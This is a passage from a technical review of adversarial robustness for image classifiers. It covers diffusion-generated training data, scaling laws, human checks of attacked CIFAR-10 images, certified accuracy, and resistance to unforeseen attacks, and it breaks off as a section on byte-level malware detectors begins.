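### Why robust learning needs more examples

A toy problem shows where the extra demand comes from. Schmidt and colleagues used it in 2018 and Carmon and colleagues in 2019, and Ouyang, Xie and Cheng (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through the Contrastive-Guided Diffusion Process*, describe it in detail. There are two classes, labelled $y=+1$ and $y=-1$. Each input is a list of $d$ numbers scattered around a class centre, $x\sim\mathcal{N}(y\mu,\sigma^2 I)$, so the classes form two round clouds centred on $\mu$ and $-\mu$. The learner flips the sign of every example from the negative class, averages the examples, and uses the result as the weights of a linear classifier:

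$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n y_i x_i,\qquad f(x)=\mathrm{sign}(\hat\theta^\top x).$$

For example, let $d$ be 3,072, as in a CIFAR-10 image, let $\sigma$ be 1, and let every coordinate of $\mu$ be 0.2. The attacker may move each value by 0.1. Each learned weight then equals 0.2 plus a random error of typical size $1/\sqrt n$. With one training example, the typical error is five times as large as the correct weight, but the classifier still gets about 98.5% of new inputs right because thousands of random errors mostly cancel.

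Under attack, errors in the weights don't cancel. The worst permitted change shifts the score by 0.1 times the sum of the absolute weights, and a weight that is mostly error adds as much to that sum as a correct one. Robust accuracy is about 1% after one example, roughly 38% after four and roughly 93% after ten, whereas clean accuracy is above 99.9% by the fourth. The attacker can exploit small errors that barely affect clean accuracy, and only more data averages them out.

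Photographs don't form round clouds of data points, so these figures don't apply to them. But theory supports the general pattern. *Improving Robustness using Generated Data* (Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues, 2021) cites the result that the amount of data needed to train a robust model grows polynomially with the number of input values.

The additional examples don't need human labels. In the toy problem, the classifier built from one labelled example could label a hundred new inputs, getting one or two wrong, and a classifier built from the average of those hundred would have a robust accuracy above 99%. Carmon and colleagues did something similar with unlabelled photographs. RobustBench lists their network at 89.69% clean and 59.53% robust accuracy, the latter about six points higher than TRADES achieved without extra images. By 2020 the best network trained with additional photographs had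 reached 65.87% robust accuracy, while the same design without them reached 57.14%. The photographs came from a collection called 80 Million Tiny Images, which its owners have since withdrawn because it contained offensive pictures. Few other image tasks have a comparable collection of extra images.

### From 50,000 photographs to millions of pictures

Gowal and colleagues' recipe starts with the original training set and nothing else. They use it to train two models: an ordinary classifier, which reaches 95.7% clean accuracy, and a diffusion model, which generates images. A diffusion model learns by repairing damaged pictures. The training program mixes a real image $x_0$ with random noise $z$,

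$$x_t=\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0+\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,z,$$

where a smaller $\bar\alpha_t$ means more noise, and the model learns to predict $z$. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time.

The next step is to generate many images and label them. Gowal and colleagues' generator produces images without class labels, so the ordinary classifier supplies them. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, instead specified a class for each image before generating it and used that class as the label. For their smallest set, they also generated five million images and kept the fifth in each class that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

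The last step is adversarial training on a mixture of the two sources:

$$\min_\theta\;\alpha\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]+(1-\alpha)\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{generated}}\Big[\max_{\delta}L(\theta,x+\delta,\hat y)\Big].$$

Here $\hat y$ is the label given to a generated image and $\alpha$ is the share of real images. Wang and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.2 for their larger sets, so a batch of 1,024 images contains about 205 real images and 819 generated ones. A ten-step PGD attack then perturbs all of them against the current network before each weight update.

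The generator makes ordinary images without reference to the classifier's weak points, and PGD attacks them only when they appear in a training batch. The recipe depends on this because the ordinary classifier labels the generated images, and it would mislabel adversarial examples made against it.

Generating the images takes a lot of compute but only has to be done once. Ouyang and colleagues put it at more than 99 days of GPU time for 100 million images. Several later studies reused the set that Wang and colleagues released.

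### From 57% to 74%

The figures below are for CIFAR-10 at the usual perturbation limit of $8/255$. All come from AutoAttack, combined with one other attack in the first four rows.

| Images added to the training set | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Real photographs from an outside collection | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| 1 million generated (Gowal and colleagues) | 86.94% | 63.58% |
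| 100 million generated (Gowal and colleagues) | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| 50 million from a better generator (Wang and colleagues) | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| 300 million from three generators (Bartoldson and colleagues) | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The first five rows use the same type and size of network, so architecture explains little of the 13.5-point difference between the first and the fifth. The later networks trained for longer, but without new images, longer training mostly causes robust overfitting. Wang and colleagues report that their generated images eliminate this overfitting. Clean accuracy rose by eight points over the same rows, which fits the view that too little data causes much of the loss in clean accuracy from adversarial training.

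Wu, Song and colleagues, in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (2025), ran a more direct comparison. They trained one network design for the same length of time on different mixtures of real and generated images, then tested it with a 40-step PGD attack. With real images alone, it reached 77.2% clean and 56.9% robust accuracy. With nine generated images to every real one, it reached 94.4% and 73.8%. The 17-point robust gain is probably somewhat inflated, because they always tested the final version of the network, and the one trained on real images alone would have suffered most from overfitting by then. Leaving out the real photographs, which the generator had already learned from, barely lowered robust accuracy, to 73.6%. Bartoldson and colleagues also trained a network only on generated images and got 71.7%, above the record at the time.

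The generator was trained only on the 50,000 original images, which raises the question of what its pictures add. Gowal and colleagues argue that useful samples must be varied and complement the training set instead of repeating it. They compared samples using features from a standard image network, and found each sample's nearest neighbour among the training images, the test images and the other samples. For pictures made by blending pairs of training images, a common technique that doesn't help adversarial training, the nearest neighbour was a training image 90% of the time. For diffusion samples, it was a training image 29% of the time and a test image equally often, much as one would expect of new photographs from the same source.

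Even poor-quality generated images can help. Gowal and colleagues fitted a simple Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and sampled a million extremely blurry images from it. Adding one of these for every four real images raised robust accuracy by 0.93 points. Images with inaccurate labels also helped. When a classifier with only 74.5% accuracy labelled a million diffusion images, the large network reached 59.8% robust accuracy, compared with 63.6% with good labels and 57.1% without generated images.

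With a better generator, far fewer images can give the same robustness. On a smaller network, one million of Wang and colleagues' images gave nearly the same robust accuracy as 100 million of the earlier ones (63.35% against 63.38%), and clean accuracy was 3.6 points higher. They attribute this to image quality, measured by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images and is zero when the two match. Their generator scored 1.97 in its basic form, and the earlier one scored 3.17. But they had also changed how the images were labeled and had filtered the one million images, so image quality may not explain the whole improvement.

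FID isn't the whole explanation. In Gowal and colleagues' comparison, a different kind of generator had a better FID than the diffusion model (2.57 against 3.15), but the network trained on its images was 2.6 points less robust. Ouyang and colleagues offer one reason why realism might be the wrong target. In the toy problem, the ideal generated data have class centres further apart than those of the true distribution, along a direction adjusted for the attack, and robust error falls as the distance between them grows. Diffusion models may happen to separate the classes a little more too, since earlier work found their images easier to classify than real ones. Huang, Chen and Lin (2026), in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, cite that finding and suggest that quality might not be the most important factor.

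### The record in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench still ranked Bartoldson and colleagues' 2024 network first, with 93.68% clean and 73.71% robust accuracy. The second-place entry, the same network with an operator called MeanSparse inserted after training, has a higher AutoAttack score of 75.28%. A further attack, which replaced the operator with a smooth approximation when computing gradients, lowered that score to 73.10%. Another network with MeanSparse likewise fell from 72.08% to 68.94%, compared with 71.07% without the operator. On RobustBench's CIFAR-100 list, the score fell from 44.78% to 42.25%, compared with 42.66% without it. All these figures are upper bounds, so the operator may not have weakened the networks, but no evidence remains that it strengthened them.

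Wu and colleagues report a higher figure, 74.97% robust and 95.76% clean, for a network that was not on the April list. The network is a vision transformer, which divides the image into patches and learns how they relate, whereas the other record networks are convolutional and build up from small neighbourhoods of pixels. Transformers were thought to need too much data to do well on CIFAR-10, and generated images removed that obstacle. The network has no add-on that might hide its gradients, so there is no particular reason to doubt the score, although the leaderboard has not run its own test. Much of the gain came from longer training. Their smaller transformer reached 71.31% after 2,000 epochs (passes over a quantity of images equal to the original training set), and the record network trained for 10,000.

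Huang and colleagues take more from the diffusion model than its pictures. To remove noise from an image, the model has to work out roughly what the image shows, and its intermediate layers hold that information. During adversarial training, they feed a slightly noisy copy of each image to the frozen diffusion model and record the activity $h^{\text{diff}}$ in its middle layers. The classifier sees the attacked image and produces its own internal representation $h^{\text{cls}}$. An added term rewards agreement between the two:

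$$L_{\text{total}}=L_{\text{adv}}-\lambda\cos\!\big(g(h^{\text{cls}}),\,h^{\text{diff}}\big),$$

where $g$ is a small network that translates one representation into the form of the other. After training, the developer discards $g$ and the diffusion model, so the classifier runs at its usual speed.

This method raised the smaller transformer's clean accuracy from 94.35% to 95.13% and its robust accuracy from 71.31% to 72.03% when training used 50 million generated images. That is below the record, but it used a fifth as many epochs and a smaller network. The method helps more when images are scarce. On a convolutional network trained without generated images, it raised clean accuracy by 4.6 points and robust accuracy by 2.4. In a control, the classifier was trained to imitate a network of the same design that had learned to classify noisy images instead of removing the noise. Robust accuracy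 was then slightly lower than with no imitation at all, so the benefit seems to depend on imitating a network that has learned to generate images.

### Larger pictures

Results beyond CIFAR-10 vary more. On CIFAR-100, Wang and colleagues reached 75.22% clean and 42.67% robust accuracy, compared with 60.86% and 30.03% for an earlier network of the same design trained on the original images alone. On photographs of house numbers, they gained about seven points.

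TinyImageNet has 200 classes of 64-by-64-pixel images. A network trained without generated images had 51.6% clean and 21.6% robust accuracy. When Wang and colleagues added images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet alone, these figures rose only to 53.6% and 23.4%. With a generator trained on ImageNet, the much larger dataset that contains TinyImageNet, they rose to 65.2% and 31.3%. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from real photographs used to train the generator but not the classifier, unlike the improvement on CIFAR-10.

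ImageNet itself is the closest test here to practical image classification, and its usual perturbation limit is $4/255$. In 2021, Gowal and colleagues used generated images to raise robust accuracy by less than a point, from 44.4% to 45.3%. In 2026, Huang and colleagues used four million images from a newer generator to raise the robust accuracy of a modern convolutional network from 49.4% to 54.3%. Aligning the network's representations with those of the diffusion model raised it further, to 56.4%. Clean accuracy rose from 71.9% to 74.4% with the generated images, and to 76.3% with alignment added. The initial weights of these networks came from a model already trained on a large body of images, so the 49.4% baseline also benefited from that earlier training.

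### A scaling law and its ceiling

If images by the hundred million bring a few points each time, how far could the method go? Bartoldson and colleagues trained eight sizes of network, from 6 to 316 million parameters, on up to 100 million images of seven different qualities. They then fitted a formula for the loss on attacked test images. With their fitted values, it simplifies to

$$L=\frac{6.69}{N^{0.24}}+\frac{9.89\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{-0.28}}{D^{0.23}}+0.48\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{0.16},$$

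where $N$ is the number of parameters and $D$ the number of training images. The first term shrinks as the network grows and the second as it sees more images. The third is a floor that neither can lower, and only better images bring it down. A separate straight-line fit converts loss into accuracy: $1.2575-0.7496\,L$.

Their record network had 366 million parameters and was trained on 500 million images, drawn with some repeats from a set of 300 million. With the best generator's FID of 1.65, the three loss terms come to 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56. The last of these is the floor, which makes up four fifths of the remaining loss. The predicted accuracy is about 74%, within roughly a point of what the network achieved.

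The formula also predicts that doubling the number of images would add only about 0.8 points, and doubling the number of parameters about 0.7. An infinitely large network trained on infinitely many images from the same generator would reach a limit of about 84%. Perfect images, with an FID of zero, would raise this limit to about 90%.

Under the scaling law, network size and the number of images should grow at about the same rate, but earlier record-setting networks were too large for the number of images they were trained on. With the same amount of computation as Wang and colleagues used, a network with less than a third as many parameters reached 71.59% robust and 93.11% clean accuracy. Scaling alone is still an impractical way to match human accuracy on attacked images, which Bartoldson and colleagues put at about 90%. They estimate that this would take around $10^{30}$ arithmetic operations,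 even with unlimited perfect images. That is about 700 million times what their record network used, or about 3,000 years on 25,000 of the best processors of 2024.

The ceiling is much less certain than the predictions near the data. No network in the experiment came close to 90%, and the linear relationship between loss and accuracy may not hold that far. A second formula, which fitted the poorest images better, puts the minimum loss at 0.52 instead of 0.48, which lowers the ceiling to 87% under the same conversion. The fitted networks were also all of one convolutional type. Wu and colleagues' transformer trained on about as many images as the record convolutional network, counting repeats, but its set of distinct images was one sixth the size, and it still scored 1.3 points higher. This result doesn't contradict the ceiling, but it suggests that the constants depend on the network's design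 and that $10^{30}$ is not a fixed requirement.

### Attacked images that people also get wrong

Bartoldson and colleagues suspected that the floor might come from the test. AutoAttack had fooled their best network on 2,629 of the 10,000 test images. Three members of the research team classified these attacked images, then the originals, and stated how confident they were. OpenAI's GPT-4, the fourth participant, classified the attacked versions.

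The three people were right about 64% of the time on average. Assuming they would also have classified the other 7,371 images correctly, which nobody checked, their accuracy over the whole attacked test set would be 90.46%. The claim that about a tenth of attacked images no longer fit their labels comes from this figure. A stricter count in the same study found 727 invalid images, or 7.3% of the test set. It treated an image as valid if two of the four participants named the original class, or if one did so with high confidence. Some of the invalid images had become a blur. For 39% of the invalid images, the network and most of the people chose the same wrong class, such as a dog where the original showed a horse.

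This is a fault in the benchmark, because an adversarial example is supposed to keep its true class and the $8/255$ limit is only a proxy for that requirement. If the altered image now looks like a dog, the benchmark wrongly penalizes a network that labels it "dog".

The size of the fault is harder to establish. Three colleagues who knew the study's purpose are a small panel with a stake in the result, as Bartoldson and colleagues partly acknowledge. The reported drop in accuracy from original to attacked images, about 25%, implies that the three misread more than a tenth of the unaltered originals, so roughly a third of their errors may reflect pictures that were already hard to classify. But the validity rule accepts some lucky guesses, which would make 727 too low. The agreement between the human figure of 90.46% and the scaling law's 90% is weaker support than it looks, since another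 reasonable formula gives 87%.

The number of invalid images also depends on the network being attacked. This attack targeted one unusually robust network, and earlier research found that attacks on robust networks fool people more readily. AutoAttack can often fool a weaker network with changes that leave the object clear to people. The share of invalid images may therefore grow as networks improve, and a list of images to exclude would need regular revision.

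Even so, the fault explains only a minority of the network's errors. Of the 2,629 images that fooled the network, 1,902 still showed the right object clearly enough to pass the validity rule. When Bartoldson and colleagues removed the 727 invalid images, the network's robust accuracy rose from 73.71% to 79.49%, and the estimated human average rose to 96.46%. The study supports calling the benchmark flawed as a measure of the last ten points or so, but not blaming it for the gap between 74% and 90%.

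### Gains that come with a proof

All the robust accuracies so far are upper bounds, because a better attack could lower them. Certified accuracy is a lower bound. It is the share of test images that the network labels correctly and for which a calculation proves that no permitted change can alter the label.

One way to obtain such a proof is to build the network so that changing every colour value by at most $\epsilon$ moves each class score by at most $\epsilon$. An attacker can then lower the winning score by at most $\epsilon$ and raise the runner-up by at most $\epsilon$, so no attack within this limit can overturn a lead of more than $2\epsilon$. At $\epsilon = 8/255$, the lead has to exceed 0.063. A network built this way fits the data less well.

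In *Raising the Bar for Certified Adversarial Robustness with Diffusion Models*, Altstidl, Dobre and colleagues (2023) trained four such designs on CIFAR-10, using seven of Wang and colleagues' generated images for every three real ones. Certified accuracy rose in all four. The largest gain at $8/255$ was 5.28 points, from 36.50% to 41.78%, with clean accuracy almost unchanged at 54.75%.

The 5.28-point gain slightly overstates the method's benefit. It comes from a network trained without dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting. Removing dropout hurt the network trained only on real images and helped the one trained with generated images. The improvement over the best previously published result was 1.39 points. It was larger, at 3.95 points, when changes were limited by their total length instead of their largest single value, with certified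 accuracy reaching 69.05% and clean accuracy 81.42%. On CIFAR-100, one network went from 9.20% to 17.28%, while the other three gained between 1.1 and 3.6 points.

The number of generated images mattered less here than in adversarial training. Going from five to ten million made little difference, and one of the four designs did best with one million. The gain depended more on how badly a network had overfitted, and was largest where accuracy on the training images far exceeded accuracy on the test images.

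Certified accuracy of 42% is far below the 74% or 75% that the best adversarially trained networks keep under AutoAttack, and the certified network also loses about 40 points of clean accuracy. Altstidl and colleagues left out ImageNet because such guarantees were barely better than random guessing there.

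## Image classifiers facing attacks they were not trained on

AutoAttack searches more thoroughly than the PGD attack used in training, but both can change each colour value by no more than a fixed amount. Real attackers don't have this limit. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of online advertisers, who alter the pixels of their ads to defeat ad blockers trained only on the previous generation of ads. Adversarial training improves accuracy much less when the attack alters images in a different way from the attack used in training.

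### Kinds of alteration

The $\ell_\infty$ limit lets an attacker change many pixels slightly. At $8/255$, the changes to a CIFAR-10 image's 3,072 colour values can add up to about 96. An $\ell_1$ limit caps that sum instead. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, set the cap at 7.8. This is enough to move about eight values from 0 to 1, but if spread evenly, it would move each value by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. The $\ell_2$ limit caps the square root of the summed squares and falls between the two.

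Attackers can shift or rotate an image. Moving it by one pixel can change the pixel values along sharp edges by far more than $8/255$, although a viewer would hardly notice. Attackers can also warp the image, alter its colours, or cover it with snow, fog or patterned noise.

Adversarial training covers only the region around each image that the training attack searches. *Auto-ART* (2026) retested ten RobustBench models under several norms (measures of perturbation size, such as $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$). Compared with accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ alone, average accuracy across the norms was 12.3 points lower, and accuracy under the worst norm was 23.5 points lower. Individual $\ell_\infty$-trained models were consistently weakest against $\ell_1$ attacks. *Towards One-for-All Robustness Across a Continuum of Threat Levels* (2026) finds that, even within one norm, ordinary adversarially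 trained CIFAR-10 networks degrade substantially when the attack size differs from the size used in training.

### When resisting one attack rules out resisting another

Tramèr and Boneh prove that some pairs of attacks force a trade-off. Their proof uses the artificial task from the debate over clean accuracy, in which one strong clue and many faint ones indicate a label $y$ that is $+1$ or $-1$. The strong clue $x_0$ equals $y$ with probability $p_0$ and $-y$ otherwise. Each faint clue follows a normal distribution centred on $y\eta$, where $\eta$ is small.

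An $\ell_\infty$ attacker who may change every value by $2\eta$ can move the mean of each weak feature from $\eta$ to $-\eta$, but can't flip the strong feature. An $\ell_1$ attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip it from $1$ to $-1$, but can barely change the sum of thousands of weak features.

Now suppose a classifier receives an input whose strong clue points to $+1$ and whose faint clues point to $-1$. It could be a positive example after an $\ell_\infty$ attack or a negative example after an $\ell_1$ attack. Both attacks produce exactly the same distribution of inputs, so any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. The error rates $R_\infty$ and $R_1$ under the two attacks must therefore satisfy

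$$\tfrac12\big(R_\infty(f)+R_1(f)\big)\;\ge\;\tfrac12 ,$$

which is no better than giving every input the same label. Tramèr and Boneh prove nearly the same bound for $\ell_\infty$ changes paired with small shifts and rotations, which can hide the strong clue by moving it among the faint ones.

This doesn't prove that photographs force the same trade-off. In the toy task the attacked input is ambiguous, whereas a person can usually recognise both a slightly rotated truck and a slightly noisy one. Tramèr and Boneh accept that their distribution is much simpler than real data, but they suggest that current networks learn superficial patterns that share some of the distribution's properties. That suggestion has to be tested on the networks themselves.

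### Training on several attacks at once

To run that test, they extended adversarial training in two ways. Both strategies create one adversarial example per type of attack for each training image. The "avg" strategy trains on all of them, and the "max" strategy trains only on the one with the highest loss. The CIFAR-10 results below cover two types of attack. One changes pixel values within an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $4/255$, half the usual size, and the other shifts images by up to 3 pixels and rotates them by up to 30 degrees. Each figure is the share of 1,000 test images that the network labels correctly under both types, often called union accuracy.

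| Training | $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ | $\ell_\infty$ and shift-rotation |
|---|---|---|
| No attacks | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| $\ell_\infty$ only | 16.4% | 8.7% |
| The other kind only | 53.1% | 0.0% |
| Both, "max" strategy | 61.1% | 65.7% |
| Best possible without a trade-off | 66.2% | 71.0% |

The last row shows the lower of two accuracies, from separate networks each trained and tested on one kind of attack. Training one network on both kinds comes within about five percentage points of that figure, so the trade-off exists on photographs but is much smaller than in the toy task. The network trained only on $\ell_1$ attacks kept 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, but training on $\ell_\infty$ attacks gave little protection against $\ell_1$ attacks.

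*Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) cautions that these accuracies might fall if the attacks were restarted from several random points. But Tramèr and Boneh report 20 restarts for their gradient attacks on CIFAR-10, so the objection may apply only to an earlier version of their paper.

Classifiers of handwritten digits were harder to defend. A network trained on $\ell_\infty$, $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ attacks together kept only about 50% accuracy under attack. Its first layer had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold, which works well against $\ell_\infty$ attacks because they can't raise a black background pixel above it. An $\ell_1$ or $\ell_2$ attack can raise a few pixels that far, but the gradient at a black pixel is zero, so PGD-style training, which follows gradients, missed the damaging examples. Attacks that don't use gradients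 found them. Adversarial training had thus caused gradient masking, which earlier researchers had found in other defences.

An attacker can also combine the two kinds of alteration, using part of the allowance on a rotation and the rest on pixel changes. A network that resists each kind separately can still fail against the combination. Combining them lowered the "max" network's accuracy from 65.7% to 56.0% on CIFAR-10, and a similar network's from 83.8% to 62.6% on digits. Combining $\ell_\infty$ and $\ell_1$ changes lowered accuracy by only about three points.

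Computation also limits both strategies, because the amount they need grows in proportion to the number of attacks. *Stabilizing Multi-Attack Adversarial Training via Bandit Optimization* (2025) describes methods that need less computation because they pick one attack at a time, either at random or with more weight on those the network currently resists least.

### ImageNet-UA

A developer can't train a classifier on an attack that nobody has thought of yet. Kaufmann and colleagues built ImageNet-UA to estimate how well a classifier would withstand such an attack. They wrote eighteen new attacks, adapted a nineteenth from earlier work, and chose eight as the core test, which defenders are not allowed to train on.

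Each attack has a set of adjustable settings $\delta$ and a function $A(x,\delta)$ that draws the altered image. In the Snow attack, for instance, $\delta$ controls the intensity of individual snowflakes. PGD then adjusts $\delta$, rather than the pixels directly, to make the classifier fail. The other core attacks warp the image (Elastic), overlay wood-grain rings (Wood), coloured polygons (Kaleidoscope) or patterned noise (Gabor), shift the colours in horizontal bars (Glitch), coarsen parts of the picture (Pixel), or change its compressed form (JPEG). The score is the mean accuracy over the eight attacks at a medium strength,

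$$\mathrm{UA2}=\frac18\sum_{A}\mathrm{Acc}(A,\epsilon_A),$$

and Kaufmann and colleagues ran a human study to check that images at this strength still show their original subject.

| Network and training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under $\ell_\infty$, $4/255$ | UA2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% |
| ResNet-50, $\ell_\infty$ attacks at $8/255$ | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% |
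| ResNet-50, $\ell_2$ attacks | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% |
| Vision transformer, $\ell_\infty$ attacks at $4/255$ | 76.8% | 57.1% | 25.8% |
| DINOv2, no attacks | 86.1% | 15.3% | 27.7% |

Training ResNet-50, a standard convolutional network, on $\ell_\infty$ attacks restored 39 percentage points of accuracy against that kind of attack but only about 8 against the unforeseen ones. Kaufmann and colleagues recommend $\ell_2$ training as the stronger baseline, but its advantage in this table comes entirely from the JPEG attack, where the $\ell_2$-trained network scored 39.7% and the $\ell_\infty$-trained network 6.9%. Over the other seven attacks, they averaged 10.2% and 10.4%, respectively.

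DINOv2, a large model trained on unlabelled images without adversarial training, had the highest score. Robustness to unforeseen attacks therefore seems to depend on general image learning as well as on adversarial training. However, UA2 is an average over attacks, and an attacker can choose the most effective one. The $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50 had only 0.3% accuracy under Kaleidoscope, so its accuracy against an attacker who can use all eight methods can't be higher than that.

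Training on stronger attacks of one kind can even reduce resistance to others. In an earlier version of the same paper, Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019) used six held-out attacks and a different score, on which 100 means matching networks trained on the attack being tested. When they raised the $\ell_\infty$ training limit from 4 to 32 brightness steps, the score against $\ell_\infty$ attacks rose from 72.1 to 88.1, but the held-out score fell from 42.3 to 31.8. A test using only $\ell_\infty$ attacks would not have revealed this decline. Training on $\ell_2$ attacks raised the held-out score from 14.0 to 50.7. Adding $\ell_\infty$ attacks doubled the computation but raised the score only to 50.9.

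Wider variety in the training images helped more. On the CIFAR-10 version of the later benchmark, an $\ell_\infty$-trained network scored 37.3%. Adding PixMix, which blends training images with fractals and similar patterns, raised this to 45.1% and clean accuracy from 89.3% to 91.4%. A network trained at the same limit on 50 million diffusion-generated images reached 51.5%. Generated images therefore seem to help against attacks other than the one used in training, although the two experiments may have differed in other ways. Kaufmann and colleagues also report a rise from 21.4% to 51.1% with a method that learns its own training perturbations, but ordinary adversarial training scores 37% to 46% in their other CIFAR-10 tables, so the true gain is probably much smaller.

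### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues (2025), in *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training*, look for something that different attacks have in common. Whatever an attack does to the pixels, it has to move the network's class scores to change the label. They prove that the gap in loss between two attacks is at most a constant times the sum of the largest score movements each can cause, plus a sampling error. So they add a penalty to adversarial training,

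$$\lambda\,\max_{x'}\|h(x')-h(x)\|_2 ,$$

where $h(x)$ is the list of class scores and $x'$ ranges over the images that the training attack can reach. The penalty resembles the one in TRADES, but measures ordinary distance between scores instead of divergence between probabilities. Both CIFAR-10 networks below trained on $\ell_2$ attacks only.

| Test | Without penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|
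| Unaltered images | 91.2% | 89.4% |
| $\ell_2$ (used in training) | 69.7% | 69.8% |
| Spatial warping | 2.1% | 48.2% |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 28.4% | 34.0% |
| Recolouring | 44.9% | 65.5% |
| Worst of the four attacks | 1.2% | 31.3% |

This is a large improvement on attacks that the network was not trained on, though clean accuracy fell by about two points and training took twice as long. The improvement was smaller on a longer list of attacks. In a separate experiment with twelve attacks and half the penalty strength, average accuracy rose from 44.3% to 48.9%, and accuracy under the worst of the twelve rose from 0.1% to 5.9%. The best variant listed, trained on $\ell_\infty$ attacks with a penalty based on random noise, reached a worst-case accuracy of 8.4%.

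Dai and colleagues also studied giving a finished network a little more training when its developer learns of a new attack. Ten passes over the training data with warped images raised the unpenalised network's accuracy on warping from 2.1% to 54.5%, but its $\ell_2$ accuracy fell from 69.7% to 45.5%. A further round on $\ell_\infty$ attacks reduced its accuracy on warping to 11.2%. Mixing old attacks into each round and keeping the penalty largely prevented these losses. After four attacks, a network trained this way had 34.9% accuracy under the worst of them, compared with 37.4% for one trained from scratch with the "max" strategy, but it took 27 hours to train instead of 61. On the other two datasets, training from scratch gave better results.

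Progress against known attacks in 2026 is steady but small. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026) sends each image through selected specialised sub-networks. On CIFAR-100, it raised union accuracy, which is accuracy under the worst of $\ell_1$, $\ell_2$ and $\ell_\infty$ attacks, from 15.9% for the best earlier method in its comparison to 18.2%. On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, union accuracy rose from 37.5% to 39.7%. *S2O* (2026) reports the best union accuracy yet at two sets of perturbation limits, but one set allows $\ell_\infty$ changes four times as large as the other. Union accuracies from different papers are comparable only if the limits match.

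### Training a skeleton classifier on a generator of attacks

The methods so far attack real training images. Zalameda, Witherow and colleagues (2026) instead trained a generator to produce adversarial examples from scratch, in *Attack Assessment and Augmented Identity Recognition for Human Skeleton Data*, a study first published at a 2023 conference. Their classifier identifies nine people by their walk. Its input is a stick figure extracted from laser-scanner video and represented by 117 numbers, which give the positions of 13 joints over three frames. Such recordings are expensive, so there are few real examples to attack.

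They started with two copies of a generative adversarial network that already produced realistic skeletons. One copy stayed fixed. The other trained to minimise

$$\alpha\,A_{\text{target}}+\beta\,D_{\text{attack}},$$

where $A_{\text{target}}$ is the classifier's accuracy on the new skeletons and $D_{\text{attack}}$ is their distance from the fixed copy's output. The result was a generator of plausible skeletons that the classifier tended to get wrong. They then added these to the classifier's training data with the correct labels. Since the generator had learned against a frozen classifier, this is adversarial retraining, not adversarial training.

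Zalameda and colleagues tested the retrained classifiers on five attack methods they call unseen. The gains below are in percentage points of accuracy under attack, averaged over ten data splits.

| Test method | Classifier first trained on real data | Classifier first trained on real and ordinary synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 7.1 | 5.4 |
| PGD | 8.3 | 6.1 |
| Momentum FGSM | 6.7 | 5.0 |
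| Basic iterative method | 13.5 | 11.0 |
| Gaussian noise | 24.0 | 1.0 |

The five methods are much less varied than they appear. PGD, momentum FGSM and the basic iterative method all repeat the FGSM step, and Zalameda and colleagues call FGSM the basis for the three. Gaussian noise doesn't search for the classifier's errors. The table therefore covers transfer only to one family of gradient attacks and to noise, and every change is a small displacement of joint coordinates. It doesn't include hidden joints or an altered gait, which someone trying to avoid recognition might find easier than editing the extracted data. Attack counts can overstate variety in larger benchmarks too. *A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) tests 23 perturbation types, but twelve of them are AutoAttack's four methods run under three norms.

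The gains are hard to interpret. Attack success counts every misclassified input, including those the classifier got wrong before the attack. Retraining raised the first classifier's clean accuracy from 66.5% to 71.5%, so part of its gain under attack probably comes from better recognition in general. The second classifier is a better test because its clean accuracy rose only from 72.2% to 72.7%, and it still gained 5 to 11 points against the gradient attacks. PGD and the basic iterative method ran with the same limit, step size and number of steps, so they should give similar results, but they differ by about five points in both columns. The individual figures therefore deserve little weight.

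Training on skeletons made by a generator gave some protection against perturbations made with gradients. But Zalameda and colleagues left tests against newly generated attacks for future work, so they report no figure for the kind of attack they used in training.

### What partial transfer is worth

An undefended network often has almost no accuracy under attack, so even weak protection may be better than none. The $\ell_1$-trained CIFAR-10 network kept 53.4% accuracy under $\ell_\infty$ attacks that reduced an ordinary network's accuracy to zero. Partial resistance also makes an attacker's old methods less reliable. Dai and colleagues found that a network with broader initial resistance was a better starting point for training on a new attack.

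Whether that gain justifies the loss of clean accuracy depends on how common attacks are. The $\ell_2$-trained ResNet-50 gained 12.3 points on the unforeseen attacks and lost 20 on clean images. If all errors matter equally, it is better than the ordinary network only when more than about 62% of inputs are attacked in these ways. Dai and colleagues' penalty offers a far better tradeoff for a developer who already uses $\ell_2$ training. It gained 46 points on warped images and lost 1.7 on clean ones, so it would be worth adding even if only one input in 25 were warped.

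These sums assume that attackers keep using a method after it starts to fail. If attackers can try several methods and keep whichever works, the relevant figure is the share of images classified correctly under every attack. In the twelve-attack test, the plain $\ell_2$-trained network averaged 44% accuracy but classified only one image in a thousand correctly under all twelve attacks.

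## Windows malware detectors that read raw bytes

PGD in its usual form doesn't work on programs. Changing every pixel of a photograph slightly still leaves a photograph, but one wrong byte can stop a program from running. Attackers can disguise programs in other ways, but producing a disguised program that still works can take more than an hour of computing. Until 2023, this had made adversarial training impractical for detectors that read whole files.

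### How a network reads a program

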